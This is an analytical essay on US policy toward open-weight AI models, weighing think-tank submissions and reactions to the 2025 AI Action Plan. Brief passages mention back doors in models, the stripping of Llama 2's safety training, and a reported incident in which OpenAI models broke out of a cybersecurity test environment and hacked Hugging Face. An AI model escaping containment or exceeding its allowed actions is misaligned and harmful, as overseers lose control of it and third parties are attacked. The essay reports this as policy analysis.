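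Reliability is a good reason to choose a model but a weaker reason to stay with it, because Chinese models can become reliable too. The point about long procurement is better, and suggests that federal support would do the most good in places like hospitals and power companies, and much less among ordinary developers, who can change models in an afternoon.

### Prizes and free hosting

IFP proposed two ways to support American open models. One was prize competitions, which the America COMPETES Act of 2010 allows federal agency heads to run. An agency sets a goal and pays only if somebody reaches it, so it risks less money than with a grant. It can require the winner to publish the model and limit entry to American people and organizations. IFP cited as precedents the Vesuvius Challenge, which led to an open model that reads carbonized ancient scrolls from CT scans, and the ARC Prize, which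 offered $1 million for the first open model to show human-level abstract reasoning.

IFP wanted some prizes to go to open models for science, including drug discovery and genomic analysis. It wanted others to go to general-purpose models that were highly reliable, came with proof that they had no back doors (hidden features that change a model's behaviour), and had demonstrably low potential for misuse "even after open-sourcing".

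Restricting prizes to Americans is less useful than it looks, because it doesn't limit who can use the winning model. A Chinese laboratory could download the model the day it was released. IFP's own objection to open datasets also applies here.

The science prizes would also bring agencies close to the limit IFP had set in biotechnology. FLI had worried about similar abilities. Most models for drug discovery or genomics are probably harmless, but an agency that pays only for published models should first check that they are safe. IFP did not ask for such a check.

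The proof about back doors may be hard to judge because, according to IFP, nobody had a reliable way to detect them. A prize is a reasonable way to pay for a solution to an unsolved problem, but the judges have to be able to recognize the solution. IFP itself thought that prizes work best where an agency can state a clear goal.

IFP also proposed that NAIRR host American open models. Publishing weights is cheap, but keeping a model available on a server costs money even when nobody is using it. A startup with a specialized model may have too few users to justify the expense. If NAIRR ran many such models on shared machines, free or at a subsidized price, customers could try them before installing their own copies.

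This would favour American models more directly than prizes would, since NAIRR could choose what to host. It would help less in the competition abroad. The Wilson Center found that NAIRR had supported researchers in all 50 states, Washington, D.C., and Puerto Rico, but it does not usually serve developers abroad who are choosing between Llama and Qwen. According to Luong, Chinese companies also charge far less than their global competitors for access to their high-end products.

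### IFP's request for fast federal evaluation

In the same submission, IFP asked the White House to turn the AI Safety Institute, which the administration later renamed CAISI, into a national-security body that reports to senior decision-makers. Its staff would assess what American and foreign models mean for national security, using technical information such as unreleased weights. They would also write reports on demand and advise on policy, such as the technical parameters in export controls.

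IFP thought the institute belonged in NIST, its parent agency, which could hire flexibly, paid well by government standards and had the trust of industry. But national security was not NIST's mission, and IFP expected that without a push from the White House, the institute would spend its time on general guidelines.

This was a sensible complement to the proposals on open models, but IFP oddly did not connect the two. It could have added a sentence asking the institute to decide which models favored attackers too heavily to publish, or making a prize or free hosting depend on the institute's tests.

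### CNAS and the uncensored Chinese models

CNAS, a national-security think tank, takes no institutional positions, so its submission gives the views of its eight authors. In *The Development of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Action Plan*, Chilukuri, Depp and colleagues (2025) asked the government to keep assessing the risks of open-weight models and to make sure it could protect "highly sensitive capabilities, if they do materialize". They shared some concerns with AI-safety groups. They wanted research into ways to stop AI from helping terrorists build biological weapons, and regular talks with China on AI security.

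Their most original idea about open models, quoted in Just Security's roundup of the March submissions, was "rapidly releasing modified versions of leading open source Chinese models" without the censorship and "core socialist values" that Chinese regulation requires. They thought this would expose a contradiction in China's approach, make Chinese AI less appealing, and let America present itself as the champion of genuine openness. It would also be cheap, since it needs only fine-tuning.

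It is unclear whether releasing American editions of Chinese models without the censorship would make Chinese models less appealing. Censorship is one of the main reasons foreign customers avoid them, and an uncensored edition would remove that reason while leaving customers building on Chinese technology. Any back door might also survive the editing, in a model the US government had vouched for.

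Editing Chinese models may also be difficult. Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency reported in *Guided Intelligence* that developers who built on these models consistently struggled to remove "information guidance", the Chinese Communist Party's policy of shaping public opinion. The agency distinguished this from simple censorship. A model's refusal to discuss the Tiananmen Square massacre is fairly easy to notice, but finding every topic on which its answers are slanted is much harder.

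Michael Depp, a co-author, returned to the idea in July in CNAS's annotated copy of the plan. He called the White House's instruction to test Chinese models for Communist Party talking points "a great first step", but wanted the government to go further and support companies, nonprofits and hobbyists who release the same models with the censorship removed. This version is more modest and probably better, because the government would not have to put its name on the models.

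### CSET and participation by smaller organizations

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) treated support for open models largely as competition policy, listing it with monitoring AI mergers and ensuring fair access to cloud computing as ways to help new companies enter the market. A passage in Just Security's roundup explains that organizations with fewer resources cannot build a base model themselves, but can use an open one to experiment and develop products.

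CSET asked the government to support open datasets and tools as well as models. The plan's section on science, which is separate from its section on open models, recommends requiring federally funded researchers to disclose non-sensitive datasets that AI models use in their experiments. That requirement would not apply to a company that publishes a model without its training data.

CSET, a research centre that studies the security effects of new technology, asked the government to fund the science of AI testing, set up incident reporting, and define which AI capabilities pose biological risks. A rule like IFP's would need such a definition, but CSET proposed it as part of biosecurity policy and did not tie it to the release of models.

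### CDT's case against restriction

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT) works on civil rights and civil liberties in the digital age. Of the four groups, CDT (2025) made the most detailed argument against restricting open models, and concluded that "the evidence does not warrant such restrictions at this time". It recognized that export limits would amount to a ban on release. If the administration did control the export of some models, CDT wanted it to exempt open ones, the opposite of FLI's request.

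Much of CDT's argument was about concentrated power. It feared a "monoculture" in which many businesses and public services rely on the same few closed systems, and a handful of companies decide what knowledge and expression those systems allow. Open models spread those decisions among more people and permit research that closed models do not, such as interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model as it produces an answer.

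CDT gave more weight than FLI to harms that AI already causes. It told the White House that NIST's standards should cover privacy violations, discrimination and systems that do not work, as well as chemical and biological weapons. It also wrote that open development "is not risk-free" and that the government should start building ways to assess and monitor open models, to tell whether restrictions might become necessary. It wanted money for testing, norms for responsible release, and consideration of what developers should have to disclose. These recommendations are close to NTIA's 2024 position, which CDT quoted with approval.

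*Reactions to the Trump Administration's AI Action Plan* (Iyer, 2025) quotes Samir Jain, CDT's vice president of policy, who called the plan "a missed opportunity" when it came out. Jain objected to its pressure on state AI laws and to its demands about ideological bias, which he thought would make the government a "Ministry of AI Truth". But the plan gave CDT much of what it had wanted on open models, and Jain listed the promotion of open-source and open-weight systems among its positive elements, along with support for evaluation and a greater focus on security.

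### The Partnership on AI's welcome

In *Understanding the US AI Action Plan*, the Partnership on AI welcomed the section on open models and the access to computing that NAIRR would provide. The group, which brings together organizations from several sectors to write guidance on responsible AI, said it had long supported open AI ecosystems as a way to share the benefits of AI widely.

It attached something like a condition, which was that policymakers keep exploring how organizations could adopt open models safely, "with responsibilities shared along the value chain". The value chain means everyone from the original developer to the final user, including those who adapt a model, host it, or build it into a product. This is good advice for a bank that wants a reliable chatbot, but it offers less protection against someone who downloads a model to misuse it, because the chain then consists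 of only that person and the developer.

The partnership also saw a gap in the plan's evaluation measures, which were mostly meant to help federal agencies. It wanted an independent "assurance" industry to test the systems that private companies sell and use. Its guidance for developers also covers evaluation, but the partnership did not propose requiring anyone to pass a test before publishing weights.

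### Whether American open models counter Chinese ones

CSET, CDT and the CNAS authors all used competition with China to argue for American open models. Keegan McBride and Dean Ball had made the argument in a November 2024 Just Security essay, which CDT cited. They wrote that open models would become building blocks for the world's digital infrastructure, and that the country that supplied them would gain strategic advantages. CDT added that DeepSeek's models repeat Chinese government talking points and might contain back doors.

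CSET argued that foreign users of American open models would come to rely on American technology, which would give the United States soft power and strengthen its alliances. It also expected some of these users to go on to pay for American subscriptions and cloud services. CSET's later paper, *Open Models, Soft Power, and the Spectrum of U.S.-China Artificial Intelligence Competition*, called for stronger support for open models, recalibrated export controls, and incentives for companies to use permissive licences.

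The Swedish tests suggest that the concern about content is well founded. The claim about reliance is weaker, because if IFP is right that most users can switch easily, they do not rely on any one supplier. Open models also appeal to foreign governments partly because they reduce dependence. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made this argument at a 2025 meeting of Asia-Pacific ministers, where he linked open models to sovereignty and privacy, according to the Wilson Center. A foreign ministry that runs an American model on its own servers can keep running it after a quarrel with Washington, which is a good reason to choose the model but doesn't give Washington much leverage.

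Events after March 2025 fit IFP's doubt fairly well. IFP's figures on downloads and Luong's on derivatives measure different things, but together they suggest that an American lead in open models was not worth much a year later. Luong describes a feedback loop in which wide adoption of Chinese models helps developers improve them, which brings more adoption. If that loop is strong, the United States will struggle to win users back, and if it is weak, a better American model could win them back quickly but then lose them to the next Chinese one. Either way, a one-off prize would do little, and sustained spending on good models looks more promising.

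The China argument is a stronger reason not to restrict ordinary open models than to expect lasting influence from them. In August, WorldECR (2025), a trade-controls publication, quoted the analyst Martin Chorzempa as saying that if Chinese companies kept publishing open models not far behind closed American ones, advanced capabilities would "proliferate no matter what the US does". His point applies equally to IFP's exception and FLI's licences.

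But Chorzempa's condition may not hold. In July 2026, CNAS (2026) discussed a Reuters report that China's Commerce Ministry had met with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, perhaps even by barring public release. Hsu (2026), in *China's AI Has a Winning Formula. America, Don't Panic*, argued that America and its allies should respond by building open models at scale instead of banning Chinese ones.

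If China held back its best models, American models would have a better chance of winning users, but the marginal risk of releasing them would also rise. Competition with China is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether to release the strongest American models.

Competition also does little to prevent misuse of Chinese models that have already been released. In August 2026, CNAS (2026) described Kimi K3, a leading Chinese open model, as cheap, good at coding and lacking guardrails. A better American model might attract Kimi's business customers, but a criminal who wants a model without guardrails has no reason to switch.

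### Which requests match the plan

The plan's actions match the groups' more general requests better than their distinctive ones.

| Request in March 2025 | Who made it | Closest measure in the July plan |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in NAIRR | CDT | Expand access to NAIRR and build a lasting operation, with no sum of money |
| Host American open models on NAIRR | IFP | Give researchers more models and computing through NAIRR, with no mention of hosting |
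| Hold prize competitions for open models | IFP | None among the actions on open models |
| Release Chinese models without censorship | Chilukuri and colleagues | Test Chinese models for censorship |
| Support open models, datasets and tools | CSET | Help small businesses adopt open models; data disclosure by federally funded researchers |
| Focus federal evaluation on national security | IFP | CAISI to lead evaluation of frontier models |
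| Monitor open models to judge whether limits are needed | CDT | Evaluation of frontier models in general, with no link to limits on release |

None of this shows that the groups influenced the plan, since many others wanted the same things. Washington Technology's *National AI Action plan should expand open-source offerings, respondents say* (2025) reported calls for open-source support, and the Open Source Initiative, which promotes open-source software, had asked the government to encourage the development and adoption of open-source AI. NAIRR had bipartisan backing before any of the groups submitted comments, and the government already had a testing body. The House Science Committee (2026) said the plan incorporates feedback from more than 10,000 public comments, but this statement doesn't identify the commenters.

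The mismatches are slightly more informative. The plan's open-model section includes neither prizes nor free hosting, and one would expect at least one of them if White House staff had drafted the section from IFP's submission.

### Who decides that a model is too dangerous

None of the groups that accepted the possibility of restriction gave criteria for deciding when to restrict a model. IFP named a category of models to keep secure, but not how to determine which models belonged in it. The CNAS authors wanted the government to be able to protect sensitive capabilities, but did not say how it would recognize them in time. CDT wanted ways of finding out whether restrictions were needed, but did not say what evidence would justify one. FLI did at least name NIST as the body that would decide.

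If no one else is responsible for deciding whether to release a model, the developer decides. A developer knows its model well, but it also wants the users and publicity that a release brings, and IFP's prizes would have added a financial incentive. The government has not since taken over the decision. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reported in August 2026 that a new federal framework lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for review, and that its text states that it does not restrict open models after their release.

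Wrongly judging a model safe can also do more harm than wrongly judging it dangerous, and is harder to undo. If an agency wrongly judges a model for genomic analysis to be dangerous and its developer keeps it closed, researchers lose some time and perhaps a startup fails, but the developer can still publish the model after a second look. If the agency instead wrongly judges it to be safe, awards it a prize and hosts it on NAIRR, someone may discover a year later that a little fine-tuning makes it useful for designing a pathogen. NAIRR can then stop hosting the model, but the weights are already on other people's computers. IFP draws its line between safe and dangerous models as if both errors were equally bad, when it ought to leave a wide margin on the dangerous side.

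IFP's own submission included a better test. To win one of its prizes for general-purpose models, a developer would have to show that the model had low potential for misuse even after publication. This puts the burden of proof on the developer, and a serious judge would have to consider what users could do by fine-tuning the model. But a developer who fails the test loses only the prize and can still publish the model. If IFP had made passing the test a condition for publishing any model near its line, its position would have been much closer to MIRI's.

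Some of the groups' other requests would help if a dangerous model became public. The CNAS authors wanted better screening by gene synthesis companies, which the plan also calls for, and by cloud laboratories, which run experiments for remote customers. The formally verified software that IFP requested would have fewer flaws for a cyberattacker to find. The incident reporting that CSET requested would help only after something had gone wrong, but the reports could warn the government before it helped to publish a similar model.

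## The Center for AI Safety's conditional objection

In March, the Institute for Progress had asked for federal support of all open models except the most dangerous. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco non-profit that works on catastrophic risks from AI, made a similar exception in July, after the plan was finished. CAIS wrote in *The AI Action Plan*, a newsletter from that month, that encouraging American companies to release open-weight models with dangerous capabilities "would be a bad policy". It added that the plan's specific measures stop short of this because they mostly give resources to academic researchers, who are unlikely to develop frontier models.

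CAIS thus objected to something the White House might have done but mostly had not. Its reassurance depends on who benefits from the recommended actions and whether a government can encourage a release without paying for it.

### Praise for the plan's safety measures

CAIS raised its objection in a favourable review of the plan. It found "a surprisingly strong focus on AI safety" and listed eight proposals that would help. They cover research into understanding and controlling models, an evaluations ecosystem, cybersecurity for critical infrastructure, secure-by-design AI, federal response to AI incidents, location checks on exported chips, national-security testing of frontier models, and biosecurity.

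CAIS did not discuss how these measures would work for open-weight models, and some would work much better than others. Biosecurity, infrastructure security and incident response would help against misuse of any model, open or closed. The research proposal would help less with open-weight models. DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, would lead work on interpretability, control and "adversarial robustness" (a model's resistance to inputs designed to make it misbehave), according to AGORA. That work could make a closed model considerably safer, but someone who has a model's weights may be able to train the resistance away.

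### Who would benefit from the recommended actions

CAIS's description fits the two actions on NAIRR, which are for researchers and educators.

It fits the proposed market for computing power less well. The White House wanted the market to help startups as well as academics, and NAIRR would only help set it up. This is the one action that could plausibly help someone build a strong new open model, since a startup that can rent a large cluster for a few months can train a model and publish it. But cheaper computing would help a startup with a closed model just as much.

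The new research and development plan would guide federal investment without giving anyone resources directly. NTIA would convene meetings for small and medium-sized businesses, which would use open models rather than build them.

Two of the five actions are for researchers and educators, two would also or mainly help businesses, and one could fit either group, so "mostly" is an overstatement. CSET's summary of the same section is more accurate because it mentions the computing market alongside NAIRR.

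CAIS's conclusion still holds, though for a different reason. None of the five actions involves asking a leading AI company to publish a model, or paying or rewarding it for doing so. That would have been a better argument than the one about academics, which is weak when applied to biological models. Biden's 2023 order set a much lower reporting threshold for these models, which implies that one could be worth watching even if it is far smaller than frontier models. A university group might well be able to train such a model.

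The White House also wanted more such models. In the Action Plan's section on scientific datasets, it proposed exploring a programme to sequence the genomes of life on federal lands, partly to provide training data for "future biological foundation models". Most of these models would probably be harmless, but even if academics don't build frontier models, they might still publish a dangerous one.

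### Encouragement without funding

If Nathan Lambert is right that someone has to fund the developers of strong open models, an endorsement without funding will not produce many new models.

CAIS was worried about a different case, in which a large company has already paid to train a dangerous model and is deciding whether to publish it. Publishing would cost the company little more, but it might hold back for fear of losing revenue, helping a competitor, or being blamed if something goes wrong. A White House statement that the decision is "fundamentally up to the developer" doesn't address the lost revenue, but it makes federal punishment look less likely. An endorsement therefore has the most influence in cases where funding matters least, so the lack of funding is weak evidence that the plan would not encourage a dangerous release.

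Outside its section on open models, the plan also tells agencies with discretionary AI funding to consider a state's "AI regulatory climate" and to limit funding where the state's rules may make that funding less effective. A state that wanted to restrict the release of dangerous models would have to consider whether it could lose federal money. CAIS criticized the funding provision in the same newsletter, but as a problem for state AI laws in general.

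Companies had reason not to rely heavily on the plan's endorsement, because a later statement could reverse it. By July 2026 there were reports that the White House was considering a ban on Chinese open-weight models. That month more than 50 companies signed an open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", arguing that open-weight models are essential to the country's position. This suggests they did not think the 2025 plan had settled the matter. It is also hard to attribute any particular release to the plan, since companies have their own commercial reasons to publish. The endorsement probably made a small difference to companies already inclined to publish.

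### The complaint about exports

CAIS was blunter about exports, writing that the plan "forgoes AI nonproliferation". The White House wanted to sell the "full AI technology stack", meaning hardware, models, software, applications and standards, to every country willing to join an American AI alliance. It reasoned that these countries might otherwise buy from China.

CAIS accepted that exports might strengthen the American position. But it worried that dangerous capabilities would pass through the buying countries to malicious actors unless the United States made sure those countries adopted strong security standards. For example, someone might steal a model's weights from a poorly guarded data center abroad. CAIS saw the plan as continuing the administration's reversal of Biden's AI Diffusion Framework.

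"Forgoes" is too strong, because one of the eight measures CAIS praised was tighter enforcement of chip export controls, with location checks. The White House still wanted to keep advanced chips from adversaries, but it gave up most of the caution about everyone else.

CAIS did not explain why it pressed this complaint harder than the one about open weights. The most likely reason is that it judged both sections by what the government would actually do. The section on open models expressed support and listed mild actions, while the section on exports committed the government to a sales campaign, and Trump signed an executive order on exports the same day.

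That is a fair way to read a policy document, but the resulting ranking of risks is odd. Publishing a model's weights makes it available to every country, allied or not, and directly to malicious actors. CAIS's remedy for exports, security standards in the receiving country, has no equivalent for a public download. The Diffusion Framework would not have helped either, because it exempted open-weight models.

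### What "Superintelligence Strategy" would keep from rogue actors

CAIS's idea of nonproliferation comes from *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), a paper published four months before the plan. The paper sets out a national-security policy for AI that may come to surpass people at nearly every mental task. Dan Hendrycks directs CAIS, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then chief executive of Scale AI, which supplies training data.

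*Superintelligence Strategy* proposes deterrence, nonproliferation and competitiveness. Deterrence is meant for states. A country that tries to dominate the world with AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project, which should discourage it from trying. Terrorists are much harder to deter, so nonproliferation aims to deny them the means. The paper warns especially about AI "hackers and virologists", systems that could give a small group the skills of an expert in either field.

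The Center for AI Safety's *Superintelligence Strategy*, a newsletter summary of the paper, describes three kinds of protection:

- **Compute security.** Governments would track high-end AI chips, monitor shipments and stop smuggling.
- **Information security.** Companies and governments would guard model weights as they guard classified intelligence.
- **AI security.** Developers would build in technical measures that detect and block malicious use. The comparison is with companies that make DNA to order and screen what their customers ask for.

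Publishing a model's weights defeats both information security and AI security. Chip tracking still works, but it does little against a small group. The Future of Life Institute's proposal has the same limitation.

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that publicly releasing the weights of a model able to help make weapons of mass destruction may be worse than having a rival state steal them. Although their strategy is very concerned with rivalry between states, this claim follows from its split between deterrence and nonproliferation. The United States can threaten a rival government, which also has its own reasons to keep such a model from terrorists, but publishing the weights gives the model to people whom nobody can threaten effectively.

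They therefore proposed a red line against open-weight "AI virologists", and concluded that governments should restrict open-weight models with advanced virology or cyber capabilities. They rejected a "hands-off" strategy, under which the government would leave developers, chips and models unrestricted. Supporters of wide release often reply that defenders get the same models as attackers. The paper's answer is that the balance between offence and defence favours attackers when an attack is cheap and the defence against it is slow.

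This line is close to the Future of Life Institute's and much narrower than MIRI's standard, which covered significant harm of any kind.

### How far the newsletter softened the doctrine

It is fair to treat the paper as CAIS's position, because CAIS's newsletter recommended the longer version to policy professionals and its advocacy arm said that policymakers "must put this strategy into action".

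In its July newsletter, CAIS kept the paper's basic distinction, objecting only to open models with dangerous capabilities. But the paper calls for restrictions, whereas CAIS said only that the government should not encourage such releases, a request the government could meet by doing nothing. CAIS quoted the line leaving the decision to the developer without challenging it, although a red line would take that decision away from the developer for some models. It also did not suggest that the plan's evaluations of frontier models should determine which weights a company may publish.

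There are innocent explanations for the omission. A newsletter for readers with no technical background is not the place for a full doctrine, and CAIS's March summary of the strategy had not mentioned open weights either. CAIS may also have wanted to reward the administration for doing better on safety than CAIS had expected, or it may have thought that no open model was yet close to the point where its objection would apply.

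If that was the reason, the margin was shrinking. In the same July issue, CAIS reported that OpenAI was treating its new ChatGPT agent as a "high" biological and chemical risk, the first of its systems to get that rating. Under OpenAI's framework, the rating meant the system could meaningfully help non-experts create known biological or chemical threats. OpenAI responded with refusal training, always-on classifiers, monitors that check the model's reasoning, and enforcement against misuse. None of these safeguards would reliably keep working if the weights were published.

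A closed model had therefore just reached roughly the level at which the paper's red line starts to matter. NTIA's "runway" argument implies that open models would later reach it too. The next item in CAIS's newsletter contained material for a stronger objection, but CAIS did not use it.

"Dangerous capabilities" is hard to define. A year later, Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* reported a review of the closed model Claude Opus 4.6 by SecureBio, a biosecurity organization. The reviewers rated the current risk of the model substantially enabling a catastrophe with known kinds of chemical or biological weapons "very low but not negligible". For novel weapons, they found low risk with substantial uncertainty. Reasonable people could disagree about which side of a red line such a model falls on, and neither the paper's phrase "AI virologist" nor the newsletter's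 "dangerous capabilities" is precise enough to settle the disagreement.

### What CAIS said about open weights in 2026

CAIS was more openly critical by August 2026. It responded to the companies' letter with the usual arguments against open weights, that malicious users can get around the safeguards and that developers have very little control after release. The letter's signatories had pointed out that open models also help defenders. CAIS replied that the balance generally favours attackers. In its example of a deadly pathogen, an advanced model might speed up work on a vaccine, but many people would die before it was ready.

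The example is convincing for biology but less so for cybersecurity, where a defender can sometimes patch a flaw before anyone exploits it. The word "generally" therefore needs more support than CAIS gave it. Some support came two weeks later, when CAIS quoted Michael Dalton, an OpenAI researcher who said that fully automated attacks were already real and who knew of no comparable demonstration of automated defence.

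The letter's signatories had asked for cheap, specialized open models for most work, "reserving frontier-scale capability for genuine frontier problems", not for everything to be open. CAIS reported this position fairly, and it leaves less disagreement between the two sides than the criticism suggests. Hendrycks, a listed author of both August newsletters, has also worked on making open release safer. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) describes the research problems that stand in the way. His co-authors on the paper include his CAIS colleague Steven Basart and researchers from Hugging Face and the UK AI Security Institute.

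CAIS did not repeat the call for restrictions from "Superintelligence Strategy" in either August issue. But it did report a finding that undermines its reassurance of July 2025. The UK institute estimated that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed models in cyber capabilities, compared with six to ten months in 2025. With a gap that short, some company will probably release an open-weight model with similar abilities within a year, so it matters little that American academics are unlikely to build frontier models.

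## The Institute for Security and Technology's warning about the limits of openness

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a Californian think tank that advises national-security officials on new technology, questioned the plan's endorsement of open weights itself, whereas CAIS had objected to a kind of encouragement that the White House had mostly not given. *IST Statement on President Trump’s AI Action Plan and Related Executive Orders* (2025) came out on 25 July, two days after the plan. It challenged the section on open models more directly than any other reaction to the published plan.

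IST liked most of the plan. It welcomed the measures against model theft, the research into interpretability and control, and the tighter controls on chip exports. Its main complaint was that the White House had neglected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with human-level abilities in all areas. IST's one paragraph on open weights was also critical.

### The tension IST saw in the plan

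The Institute for Security and Technology (IST) noted "a tension" in the first pillar of the AI Action Plan between protecting and advancing American AI innovation, investing in AI control, and prioritizing open-source and open-weight models.

IST had a particular reason to question why the government encourages companies to post model weights online, because it works on how to stop China from stealing them. It runs a task force to help AI companies reach Security Level 5, the top level of the RAND framework, which is meant to keep out the most capable states. In its March submission, *Comments in response to the OSTP's Request for Information* (2025), IST wanted the leading companies to be able to adopt that level within one to three months of deciding to.

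The three aims conflict only if the weights are dangerous, because then it makes little difference whether an adversary steals or downloads them. If weights matter because they are valuable property, the government can sensibly protect companies that keep theirs secret and let others give theirs away. So IST needed to argue that some weights are, or will be, dangerous.

IST began its warning by crediting the open-source movement with improving software's quality, accessibility and security, but it called openness in model weights "fundamentally different" without explaining why.

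The institute could have given good reasons for its warning. Programmers can read source code to find and fix a flaw, but nobody can read a model's billions of weights that way. Lawfare has pointed out that people who download a model like Meta's Llama 3.2 can adjust its weights but cannot retrain it from scratch, because Meta does not publish the training data. Probably the most important difference is that someone running flawed software is usually the potential victim and will install the patch, while someone misusing a model has an incentive to keep the old version.

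The companies that defended open weights in July 2026 disagreed. They argued in a letter published by Microsoft (2026) that closed models can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, while open models let many researchers examine their behaviour. This scrutiny is a real benefit, similar to that of open software, but it helps people find problems more than it helps them fix copies already distributed.

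IST conceded that the frontier models of July 2025 "may not yet require strict security or containment measures". It expected this to change, and thought that controlling future models would involve "risks akin to nuclear proliferation". It added that some sectors, such as biosecurity, already faced such challenges, which is hard to reconcile with the concession. IST also thought the change could come soon. In March it had written that AI might begin automating AI research as early as late 2025, and quite likely in 2026.

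### IST's earlier study of access

IST traced its work on AI risk back to a study of "open access" models. *How Does Access Impact Risk?* (Brammer, 2023) drew on six months of interviews, surveys and closed meetings with people from AI companies, think tanks and universities. Nathan Lambert, who later criticized the plan for doing too little for open models, contributed to the study, though contributors did not necessarily endorse every conclusion.

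Brammer thought the choice between "open" and "closed" was too crude, and set out seven levels of access:

- **Level 0, fully closed.** Nobody outside the developer can use the model.
- **Level 1, paper publication.** The developer describes the model in a technical paper.
- **Level 2, query access.** Users send requests to the developer's servers and get answers back.
- **Level 3, modular access.** The developer still hosts the model but shows researchers more of its workings.
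- **Level 4, gated download.** People can download the model after registering or applying.
- **Level 5, ungated download.** Anyone can download it, but the developer keeps some components back.
- **Level 6, fully open.** Everything is available.

An ordinary open-weight model falls between the last two. Brammer listed Mistral 7B as fully open, although Mistral did not publish its training data.

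She rated each level for six kinds of risk. Malicious use and bias need no explanation. A "race to the bottom" is competition that leads developers to cut corners on safety. "Capability overhang" means abilities the developer did not foresee. "Compliance failure" means that nobody can enforce the rules on how people use a model, and "taking the human out of the loop" covers models that act, or even copy themselves, without human oversight. These are the ratings for five of the seven levels:

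| Risk | Fully closed | Query access | Gated download | Ungated download | Fully open |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race to the bottom | Low | Low | Medium-high | High | High |
| Malicious use | Low | Low-medium | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Capability overhang | Low | Low | Medium-high | Medium-high | High |
| Compliance failure | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
| Human out of the loop | Low | Low | Medium | Medium-high | High |
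| Reinforcing bias | Medium-high | High | Medium | Medium | Medium |

The risks of capability overhang, compliance failure and taking the human out of the loop increase most when the model leaves the developer's servers. Malicious use and the race to the bottom rise by only one step then, because Brammer already rated both as medium risks under modular access. Adding a registration form to a download helps only a little. Meta released its first LLaMA model in February 2023 to approved researchers only, and the weights leaked online a week after the company began taking access requests. For malicious use, Brammer also cited researchers who had removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200.

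Brammer concluded that wider access increases most of the risks and "may facilitate entire categories of risk that cannot be rolled back". She accepted that openness brings transparency and competition, but thought developers could get many of the same benefits from controlled access.

The ratings are a working group's judgment and are less solid than they look in a table. Brammer acknowledged that no known study had found a model escaping human oversight. The rating for the race to the bottom depends on the assumption that the winner takes the whole market. The table also leaves out benefits. Brammer asked whether readers of technical papers could have learned the same things elsewhere, which is close to NTIA's idea of marginal risk, but she did not apply that question to weights.

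A bigger limitation, for the purposes of the 2025 statement, is that the ratings do not vary with a model's capability. The study supports IST's view that publishing weights is riskier than offering a service, but it doesn't help determine when a model becomes too dangerous to publish, which was the subject of IST's warning.

IST's March submission, made before the plan appeared, cited the study and *A Lifecycle Approach to AI Risk Reduction*, a follow-up on malicious use, but made no specific request about open weights. The White House's endorsement of open-weight models seems to have prompted IST's challenge.

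### How far the nuclear comparison holds

IST devotes only part of one sentence to its comparison with nuclear proliferation, but the comparison is common. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from the nuclear age.

The comparison between AI and nuclear technology holds best for dual use. *AI and the A-bomb* (Klyman and Piliero, 2024) noted that an AI system that helps scientists make new drugs could also help a terrorist make neurotoxins, much as nuclear reactions can power a city or destroy one.

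The nuclear analogy also holds for the spread of a capability to weaker actors. Few groups can build a nuclear bomb, because enriching uranium takes an industrial plant, and few can train a leading model, because that takes a great many advanced chips. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) compares training to enrichment for this reason. Publishing a model's weights lets a person with moderate expertise skip the expensive training step, just as handing out enriched uranium would let a group skip enrichment.

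Unlike enriched uranium, a model's weights can be copied at almost no cost, and whoever gives them away still has them. Nuclear inspectors can weigh material and check it against the records, but nobody can take an inventory of copied files. Klyman and Piliero observed that moving reactors, centrifuges and scientists across a border is relatively easy to notice. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* draws a comparison with enrichment but finds "no obvious parallels in nuclear proliferation to the release of model weights". *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) identifies the speed at which AI spreads as the key difference between AI and nuclear technology.

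Nuclear technology and AI also differ in their civilian uses. The United States has nuclear energy arrangements with nearly 50 countries. Typically, the partner agrees not to enrich uranium and gets fuel for its power stations, so it gives up little that it needs for electricity. By contrast, Klyman and Piliero pointed out, no particular "mode" separates peaceful AI systems from harmful ones. A government can't withhold a strong open model from terrorists without also withholding it from hospitals and security teams.

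In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing a cybersecurity test broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face. Uren (2026) reports in *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* that Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack with leading closed models, but their safeguards blocked the work because they could not tell a defender from an attacker. The company then ran GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own machines and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Uren also expected open models to be capable of the same kind of attack before long, so the case supports both IST's worry and the argument against restriction.

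Models also do damage less directly than nuclear weapons, which makes them less alarming. Someone with a model's advice on making a pathogen still needs equipment, materials and some skill, so governments have further chances to stop an attack, for instance at the companies that sell synthetic DNA.

The nuclear comparison conveys the danger fairly well but is a poor guide to the remedy. Nuclear controls work because the material is scarce and hard to move. Published weights are neither, so any limit would have to take effect mostly before release. Klyman and Piliero thought that copying nuclear controls would fail, and suggested that governments consider requiring rigorous risk assessments in secure facilities before deployment, as with dangerous pathogen research.

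MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, was more hopeful about controls after release. He argued that a ban on a dangerous model could cover Hugging Face and the large cloud companies, and would drive the model underground, where ordinary businesses would avoid it. Such a ban would probably reduce casual misuse, but it would not do much to stop a determined group that already had a copy.

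Hatz defended the analogy even where it fails, because it is useful to learn that a nuclear policy would not work for AI. On that view, IST's comparison was a reasonable way to start a discussion, and IST used it only for that purpose.

### Chinese laboratories and the reply to IST

IST also warned that sharing powerful models freely with "Chinese labs and military entities" could undermine American efforts to restrict their access to AI. A Chinese developer that downloads an American model gets the result of a large training run without needing the chips that export controls deny it.

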